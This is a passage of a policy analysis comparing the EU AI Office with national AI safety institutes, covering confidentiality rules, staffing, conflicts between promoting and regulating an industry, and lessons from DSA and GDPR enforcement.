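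Work on methods can still help the AI Office. The guidance builds mainly on a NIST draft and notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. If the Commission used methods that CAISI had helped write, an American developer would find it harder to call the test arbitrary. CAISI could then strengthen enforcement of a law it is supposed to resist, at least where it considers that law burdensome.

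### What the AI Office may share

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to keep the information it obtains confidential. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, this protects trade secrets, other business information, investigations and national security.

The Commission may share confidential information outside the EU, but only with "regulatory authorities of third countries", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*. The exchange must be necessary and comply with international and trade agreements. The Commission must also have an arrangement with the receiving authority that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

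Most of the institutes would probably fail the first condition because they are not regulators. South Korea's science ministry might qualify because it enforces the AI Basic Act, but that would not automatically allow the Commission to send documents to the Korean institute.

The AI Office can still discuss its own test methods and code, and findings that are already public. It could presumably share a company's information if the company agreed. A separate paragraph, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, preserves the right of the Commission and national authorities to exchange warnings. That paragraph names only EU and member state bodies, so it probably would not cover sending a confidential warning to London or Washington.

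Members have not settled how open they should be with each other or the public. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed that others should in principle be able to repeat an evaluation, but left open what information to share. Canada's institute later argued for as much transparency as possible, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or get around safeguards. That exception covers dangerous knowledge, but not the trade secrets a company gives an institute under an agreement.

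### An institute's test as evidence in a European case

EU courts generally weigh evidence freely, so the Commission could probably cite an institute's test results. These would be most useful at the start of a case. For example, a British report on a dangerous model could lead the Scientific Panel to issue an alert or the Commission to begin its own evaluation.

It would be harder to base a fine on such a report. The company has a right to respond, and it would want to know which version of the model the institute had tested and with what settings. The network's report on AI agents would not help because it does not name the models. An institute's own assessment may name the model, as the Kimi K3 assessment did, but the institute might have promised the developer to keep the details secret.

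The Commission could avoid most of these problems by repeating the test under its own powers of access. It could also appoint the institute's specialists as independent experts, although the institute's agreements with AI companies might raise questions about conflicts of interest.

A company might therefore worry that anything it shows an institute could be used in a European case, even if the institute never sends the Commission a confidential document. The AI Office could learn what to ask for from a published finding. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes trade secrecy claims as a challenge for enforcement, but a company can hardly claim secrecy for something an institute has already published.

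A company might worry that an institute will pass its findings to the AI Office. For a model already on sale in Europe, this is a fairly weak reason to refuse the institute access, since the Commission can demand the same access itself. It is a stronger reason for a model still in development, because lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers testing before release, so the institute might see a problem that the AI Office had no clear right to ask about. Pre-release access is also what the institutes most want to keep. They could reassure companies by promising not to pass anything on, but then the AI Office, the only network member that could order a provider to fix the model, might learn of a danger too late.

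It is unclear how often this worry affects companies' decisions. The best-documented interruption of access, in September 2026, followed a request from the US government and was apparently unrelated to European enforcement.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments. They assess existing research on non-military AI and write an annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Governments discuss the report at a separate meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

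The panel cannot require anything of companies or governments. Developers can refuse to give it a model or answer its questions, and governments can ignore its report. The EU's Scientific Panel also only advises, but the Commission can respond to its alerts by demanding access to a model. No UN body has comparable power over AI companies.

The UN panel has a much broader base than the International Network. China and most developing countries are outside the network but have a vote in the General Assembly. They may find it easier to accept a warning from the panel than from a group of mostly rich countries, though that depends on whether they regard the experts as independent.

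### The Manchester Compact

Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, links the proposal to a letter dated the day before, in which the AI Security Institute's directors warned that no known method can ensure that a model always does what its developers intend. Burnham wants governments to agree on the four guardrails he has set out for Britain, including human intervention and incident reporting. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) links the plan to the G20 summit that Manchester will host in 2027.

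In December 2026 the Compact was still a proposal. Even if every G20 government accepted it, it would normally be only a political promise, because the G20 has no power to make law or punish a member. Governments could criticise one another for breaking the promise, but to make developers report incidents or accept independent checks, they would have to pass their own laws or, in the EU, use the AI Act. The Compact would therefore change least in the EU, which already has a reporting duty for the most capable models, and could change more in Britain and the United States.

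American support is doubtful. Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, reports that President Trump rejects the global AI rules that Burnham promoted at the UN in September. Enikos, a Greek news site relaying a Politico report, lists China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable as further obstacles. Its headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing". A smaller coalition could agree on stricter terms, but without the United States it would lack the home government of most leading developers.

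The International Network could help with the Compact's independent checks, which need agreed tests. Britain already coordinates the group that is writing them. But the testers would also need access to the models, and a promise between governments would not oblige any developer to give it.

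## How the breadth of a remit affects enforcement

The European AI Office has a broader remit than the national institutes, and it is the only body in this table with legal powers over developers.

| Body | Research | Innovation | Deployment | International engagement | Binding powers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | Studies systemic risk, funds AI research | Supports start-ups and wider use of AI | Supervises models and some systems | Promotes the EU's approach abroad | Information, access, corrective measures, fines | Legal right, after informal talks |
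| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Main task | Free evaluation software | Tests before and after release | Coordinates the International Network | None | Agreements, open weights |
| CAISI (United States) | Measurement methods, guidelines | Voluntary industry standards | National security tests | Defends American interests | None | Agreements, open weights |
| J-AISI (Japan) | Still building capacity | Guides and tools for business | Few tests of advanced models | Standards committees, joint tests | None | Agreements |
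| AI Safety Institute (South Korea) | Safety research | Left to the science ministry | 42 evaluations by April 2026 | Joint tests | None, but the ministry has some | Agreements, open weights |
| Digital Trust Centre (Singapore) | Trust technologies | Mostly left to IMDA | Mostly left to companies | Joint tests, red-teaming challenge | None | Agreements, open weights |
| INESIA (France) | Evaluation | Economy ministry helps lead it | Can support national regulators | Network member | None | Agreements, open weights |

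Among the national institutes, the breadth of a remit is unrelated to legal power. J-AISI's work ranges from robotics to the role of chief AI officer, while the British institute concentrates on a few serious risks, and neither can compel a developer to do anything. The effect of breadth on a body that already has powers is less clear. Critics argue that a broad remit leaves too few staff for each task and makes a regulator lenient towards an industry it also promotes. Defenders reply that testing, standards and enforcement need the same experts.

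### Staff for enforcement

In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) reported on 28 July 2026 that the AI Safety unit, which would use the Commission's powers over model providers, had 36 people. Those powers began five days later. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that Virkkunen told the European Parliament before August that the unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, and the whole Office more than 140. Uuk cites a New York Times article from late September that also gives about 40 for the unit. The counts may differ because people left in between, or because one includes temporary staff and the other does not.

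The think tank Pour Demain recommended a much larger number: at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph reports the recommendation but not the calculation behind it, so it is hard to judge how many models or cases those 160 people would handle. Comparing 160 with 36 also exaggerates the gap, because the Regulation and Compliance unit works on model rules too. The two units together had 71 people in the summer of 2026. Measured against that, the Office would need a little more than twice its present staff instead of more than four times. But some of the 71 spend their time on AI systems or on coordinating member states, so the real gap is probably somewhere in between. (When Transformer wrote in 2025 that 160 people might be too few, it meant the staff of the entire Office.)

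The roughly 40 posts planned for 2027 are for technologists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, according to the European Commission's recruitment notice *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). If the Office fills them all and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people at the end of that year. This total may be optimistic. The posts depend on the 2027 budget, and the Commission may postpone or stop the recruitment. The first contract lasts one year, with extensions up to six, which is unlikely to attract many people who have permanent jobs at AI companies. Applicants must also be EU citizens, so most staff of the British and American institutes cannot apply. The 38 additional people that Fortune (2026) mentioned in July may be largely the same posts, in which case adding the two figures would overstate the growth.

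The new work created by the AI Omnibus could occupy all of these 40 recruits. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in November 2025, in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, that the Office wanted another 53 people to enforce more of the AI Act centrally and to run a regulatory sandbox. By that estimate, the 40 recruits would not cover the new work, and the team that supervises models would gain nobody. The law as adopted may require fewer people because it leaves some systems with national authorities, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in its summary, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

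The new work also competes with model supervision for attention. Since August the Office has had to deal with unlabelled deepfakes, and with chatbots that fail to tell people they are talking to a machine, where the systems involved are ones it supervises. It also enforces the Act's bans against the providers of these systems. Politis gives the maximum fine for a banned practice as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the percentage for a breach of the model rules. A chatbot that produces sexual images of real people will cause a public outcry within days, while an evaluation of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may take months and interest few people outside the field. If the same small group of specialists has to do both kinds of work, they will probably put off the evaluation.

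A broader enforcement remit takes staff time, but it is much less clear that the European AI Office's promotional tasks do. The Office's staff shortage goes back to a budget decision made before it opened. Euronews reported in February 2024 that the Commission did not expect any extra money for the Office in the EU's long-term budget for 2021 to 2027. The Commission planned for about 100 staff, 20 of them transferred internally. Denmark, Finland and Sweden asked for assurances that this would be enough. In December 2024, an article in the European Business Review put the Office's staff at about 85, of whom only about 30 worked specifically on implementing the AI Act.

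Enforcement accounted for roughly 35% of the AI Office's staff at an earlier count, and the two enforcement units made up about half by the summer of 2026. The counts may define enforcement differently, but they suggest that its share grew while the Office kept all its other tasks. Closing the innovation units would not necessarily strengthen enforcement, because an official who runs a robotics funding programme can't simply start testing models for cyber risks. The Office would still have to recruit testers on Commission pay.

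### Regulators that also promote an industry

Even a well-staffed regulator may hesitate to act against an industry that it wants to see grow. Eric Biber's law review article *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) argues that American agencies with several goals tend to neglect secondary goals that conflict with their main one, especially when the results are hard to measure. This is a problem for safety because an office cannot count the accidents it has prevented the way it can count the start-ups it has helped.

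In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), Christopher Carrigan found that American regulators with other duties tended to get worse performance ratings than agencies with a single function, but he doubts that splitting them is always the remedy. His main case is the Minerals Management Service, which both collected revenue from offshore oil and regulated drilling until the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. Carrigan attributes much of its weak regulation to politicians and a public who wanted more oil, and who would have pressured a separate regulator too.

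The best-known split is that of the US Atomic Energy Commission. A 1954 law told it both to encourage private nuclear power and to make sure reactors were safe. Two years later, a group of companies wanted to build an advanced reactor, Fermi 1, between Detroit and Toledo. The agency's safety advisers reported that there was too little information to be confident the reactor would be safe there. The agency, which wanted private companies to build reactors of this type, withheld the report and granted a construction permit anyway. In 1966 part of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The accident doesn't prove the advisers were right about the site, but it is hard to imagine an agency with no stake in the project keeping their report from the public.

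The Atomic Energy Commission tried to solve the problem internally in 1961 by putting its regulatory staff under a separate director, who still answered to the same commissioners. This did not satisfy critics for long. In the early 1970s specialists from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the agency's assumptions about emergency cooling, which is meant to stop a reactor from melting down. Congress abolished the agency in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation in January 1975, and a different body took over development.

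Many of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff came from its predecessor, and their habits seem to have come with them. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that the old attitude of promoting nuclear power still influenced the regulator. American politicians have since worried that it is too cautious, and in 2024 Congress told it to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. A regulator whose only goal is safety can be too cautious because it gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for cheap electricity.

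Like the Atomic Energy Commission after 1961, the AI Office has separate units for supervision and promotion under the same leadership. *The European AI Office*, an official EU page on data.europa.eu, describes the Office's mission as "to support those building Europe's AI future". The sandbox brings the two tasks especially close together. Under the draft of the Omnibus published by the Council of the EU, it would cover the systems that the Office supervises, and one of its purposes would be to speed up access to the EU market. The 2024 Act spares companies in a sandbox from fines if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. If the Office gave a company bad guidance, it would have to admit its own mistake before it could act against the product.

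The Atomic Energy Commission had put its money and reputation into the reactors it licensed, whereas the AI Office mostly promotes European start-ups and the use of AI by European companies. The Office's strictest rules fall mainly on American developers, so any leniency would be more likely to benefit a European developer such as Mistral AI. The European Commission has not published a list of the Office's requests, which would help show whether it has asked Mistral the same questions as OpenAI. South Korea's science ministry, which both promotes Korean foundation models and enforces the AI Basic Act, resembles the Atomic Energy Commission more closely.

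There is little evidence that promotional tasks have softened European enforcement. Mätzler found the Office "very cooperative" until its first requests for information in August. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, thinks that enforcement falls short and that the Commission's working methods are unsuited to such fast developments, but this is a criticism of slow procedures rather than of a conflict of interest. The New York Times article that Uuk cites suggests a political cause: in September, von der Leyen and the other commissioners had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, because of the economic and geopolitical disadvantages if other countries did not follow. An independent agency might remove this pressure, but separating the tasks inside the Commission would not, because an enforcement office with no promotional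 tasks would still need the commissioners' approval for a fine.

### Whether enforcement benefits from shared expertise

A regulator that also develops tests can use the same people for both. According to the Office's recruitment notice, a technology specialist may develop benchmarks, evaluate models, and investigate suspected breaches in a team with lawyers, sometimes jointly with national authorities. This should make for better cases, because someone who has built a benchmark knows how a company could get a misleadingly good score on it. Work on standards also benefits, since an official who has seen a vague rule fail in an investigation can argue for clearer wording in the next standard.

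Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, thought the bodies enforcing the Act might become the core of larger "digital agencies" that pool expertise and enforce several digital laws. One option they favour for national authorities is a competence centre inside an existing regulator, such as a banking supervisor, where computer scientists and lawyers form a team for a particular case. This would bring AI specialists together with people who already know the industry.

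The need for shared knowledge justifies only part of the AI Office's breadth. Testing, standards and enforcement need the same knowledge of models, but funding a cancer project or helping a start-up find computing power needs different knowledge. The innovation unit might help a supervisor learn which rules small companies find unworkable, but the supervisor could also learn this by consulting those companies.

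Working in the same institution also does not guarantee that teams will share what they know. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), so it supervises the same product under two laws. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, argues that both laws are needed. The DSA covers risks from how people use ChatGPT, for example in elections, but does not regulate how OpenAI trains its models. Böswald regards the institutional link as the main remaining gap and recommends that the two Commission teams connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix.

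Shared expertise also creates a conflict of interest. The AI Office organised the drafting of the Code of Practice, helps the Commission judge whether the Code is adequate, and checks whether companies follow it. If the Code specified the wrong tests, the people best placed to notice would be those who had worked on it, and they would have a reason to overlook the mistake. The Federation of American Scientists made a similar criticism of the NSA's double role in the American tests. An outside body that can contradict the Office would help, and the Scientific Panel may turn out to be one.

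### Trust and talent in the narrow institutes

The British institute has found it easier than the AI Office to attract technical staff. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, told Transformer in 2025 that freedom from much of the usual bureaucracy let it operate like "great startups within government". The institute also had more money, with £100 million at the start compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office, according to figures Transformer cites from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. At least two people moved from the Office to the institute that year. This proves little by itself, but evaluators are so scarce that losing even a few harms the Office.

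A narrow remit is probably not the main reason for Britain's success. South Korea's institute also has a narrow remit but only six evaluators, and CAISI, whose remit is fairly narrow, lost two directors in four months. Britain's institute differs in having money, freedom in hiring and, for most of the time, the prime minister's support. A government could give a regulator all of these. Financial regulators in several countries, including Britain, already have their own pay scales to compete with banks for staff.

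The argument about trust is better founded. Soder and Prović observe that the British institute increasingly presents itself as a technical partner to industry because it has no enforcement powers. A developer may show a partner an embarrassing test result that it would hide from a regulator. According to Pisonero Hernández, Anthropic had offered its frontier model Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, before the Commission gained the power to demand access to such models in August. ENISA cannot enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The offer fits the argument, but other motives may have mattered more to Anthropic, since ENISA could help it find and fix vulnerabilities, and the company could present the offer as a good deed.

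This kind of trust has limits. In September 2026, a request from the US government was enough to interrupt Britain's access. If a trusted institute gets a worrying result, it also has to find somebody with the power to act on it.

A government could get some of both advantages by keeping a narrow institute next to a regulator. Novelli and colleagues favour something like this at EU level. They compare enforcement inside the Commission, enforcement by separate agencies, and a hybrid in which agencies work closely with a Commission department, and they expect the hybrid to be the most robust. The EU chose enforcement inside the Commission, but ENISA's support for the AI Office, which Virkkunen mentioned in the same answer to Parliament, moves the EU's arrangement slightly towards the hybrid.

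The Office could also borrow expertise from outside the EU. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Looking ahead* (2025) suggests that the AI Office and the British institute develop consistent evaluation metrics and meet regularly to interpret results, but work separately where confidentiality requires it. This exception is a problem because regulators most need to know about a company's security and failures, which are also what the company most wants to keep confidential.

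### The Digital Services Act and the GDPR

Two older EU laws show how central and national enforcement differ. The Commission enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA) against the largest online platforms. National data protection authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. When a company operates in several countries, the authority in the country where it has its European headquarters normally leads the case. For many American technology companies, that is the Irish authority. Authorities in other countries can object to its draft decision, and a board of all the authorities settles the dispute.

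| Law and enforcer | Start of the rules | Fine | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Commission | August 2023 | X, €120 million, December 2025 | 27 months |
| GDPR, France | May 2018 | Google, €50 million, January 2019 | 8 months |
| GDPR, Ireland | May 2018 | Twitter (now X), €450,000, December 2020 | 31 months |
| GDPR, Ireland | May 2018 | WhatsApp, €225 million, September 2021 | 39 months |
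| GDPR, Ireland | May 2018 | Meta, €1.2 billion, May 2023 | 60 months |

On these dates, the GDPR produced a large fine well before the DSA did, although people often cite it as the example of slow enforcement. France could act quickly against Google because the company's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions, so France did not have to leave the case to Ireland. The Irish cases show that objections from other authorities usually slowed the system down. Ireland first proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million. Other authorities objected, the dispute went to the board, and the fine rose to €225 million, which corrected what most of the other regulators saw as an error. If the Commission proposes too small a fine under the AI Act, nobody has a comparable right to make it reconsider.

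Central enforcement looks better at the start of a case. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, less than four months after the rules began to apply to the largest platforms, and later opened others against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. One case ended quickly, without a fine. The Commission opened it in April 2024 over a scheme that rewarded users of the TikTok Lite app for watching videos, and by August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the scheme from the EU. The AI Act also allows this kind of settlement.

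Christoph thinks the early cases made platforms take the law more seriously, but measured results are less encouraging. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) describes research that used AI to classify posts from 2023 and 2024 and found no overall decline in harmful content after the DSA took effect, though some platforms improved. The posts date from before the first fine, so the research can't show whether fines work, but it suggests that opening a case is not enough to change a whole industry. A separate assessment of the EU's disinformation code found that Google and TikTok had stronger frameworks than Meta and Microsoft.

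If the AI Act followed the DSA's timetable, the first fine for a model provider would come around November 2028. It could take longer because, as Christoph notes, the DSA team had a larger staff and years of experience with competition cases. Companies can also go to court over whether the strictest rules apply to them at all, as Zalando and Amazon did under the DSA. Novelli and colleagues expect developers to do the same when the Commission classifies a model below the computing threshold as posing systemic risk.

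The directorate-general that enforces the DSA also promotes Europe's digital economy, while most data protection authorities deal with little besides data protection. The directorate-general was quicker than Ireland's data protection authority and slower than France's, in both cases because of who had to agree before a decision could be made. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how breadth affects enforcement.

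### The study of delayed releases

Opponents of strict rules argue that enforcement keeps new models out of Europe. The best evidence on this is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It records whether each model reached the EU and Britain later than the United States, or not at all, and gives the most likely reason, judged from public sources. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in Britain.

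That makes 68 cases, though a model that was late in both markets was probably counted twice. The researchers tentatively name regulation as the main cause of 56 and other factors, such as a shortage of computing power or missing languages, as the main cause of nine. The regulation was mostly data protection law, particularly over whether a company may train a model on personal data. Features involving images, sound or live video met more obstacles than text. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, and *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) presents this as the study's main finding.

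The finding about the AI Act is weaker than the headline suggests, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the study period and the Commission could not yet enforce any of them. The study therefore does not measure how enforcement affects releases, which would require data from after August 2026.

The attributions to data protection law also call for some caution, because the public sources behind them often repeat what the companies said, and a company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it for a delay. Meta accounts for much of the pattern, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU and about 15% in Britain. The sample contains only American developers. The study also doesn't show that the delays were bad, since a company may have used the time to fix a real privacy problem. Most of the delays probably did little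 harm to users, because Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time, and the EU waited only once, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, which arrived 71 days late but was already available to European developers through an API.

The gap between 11% and 7% is more relevant to enforcement, because Britain and the EU had broadly similar data protection laws. GovAI thinks the likely reasons are that the EU enforced its law more aggressively and was slower to clarify how it applies to language models. Britain has one data protection regulator, while the EU has at least one in every member state, and these presumably take longer to agree on what the law means. If so, the study offers some support for supervising models centrally, as the AI Act does. But the EU also differs from Britain in its languages and in how seriously companies take its threats, and no one has separated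 these effects.

John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Euronews that policymakers should consider the risk that regulation delays access to the latest models. But delays became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be the greater obstacle to European access, and the dispute over British testing a few months later fits that view.

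### Why one supranational case proves little

The AI Office differs from the national institutes in at least three ways. It has a broader remit, it has legal powers, and it belongs to a supranational body. If it enforces the model rules slowly, the cause could be its promotional tasks. It could equally be the procedures that come with legal powers, since the Commission has to hear a company before fining it, whereas an institute can contact a company informally. Or it could be the commissioners at the top, who have to consider trade with the United States. Comparing results cannot separate these explanations, because there is only one such body and all three would lead to much the same behaviour.

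South Korea's science ministry is a better second case than the DSA, which is enforced by the same directorate-general as the AI Act, under the same commissioners. The ministry combines a broad remit with legal powers at national level, so it could help to show whether breadth matters when the regulator is not supranational. But it has promised not to impose fines until at least 2027, and its maximum fine is so low that a company might ignore it whatever the ministry's remit.

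Internal documents or accounts from former officials would be more useful evidence, because they could show whether the AI Office's innovation unit had ever persuaded the supervisors to drop a question or delay a case. Without that evidence, people will tend to take a slow case as confirming what they already believed about the Office.

The member states may offer a better comparison because they all have to enforce the same rules on AI systems, but through very different bodies, from a single commissioner in Cyprus to about 15 regulators in Ireland. Researchers could compare how quickly broad and narrow authorities act on similar complaints. They would have to account for each country's size and wealth, and the results would apply to AI systems, not general-purpose models. Most of the relevant cases will begin only after the main rules for high-risk systems take effect in December 2027.
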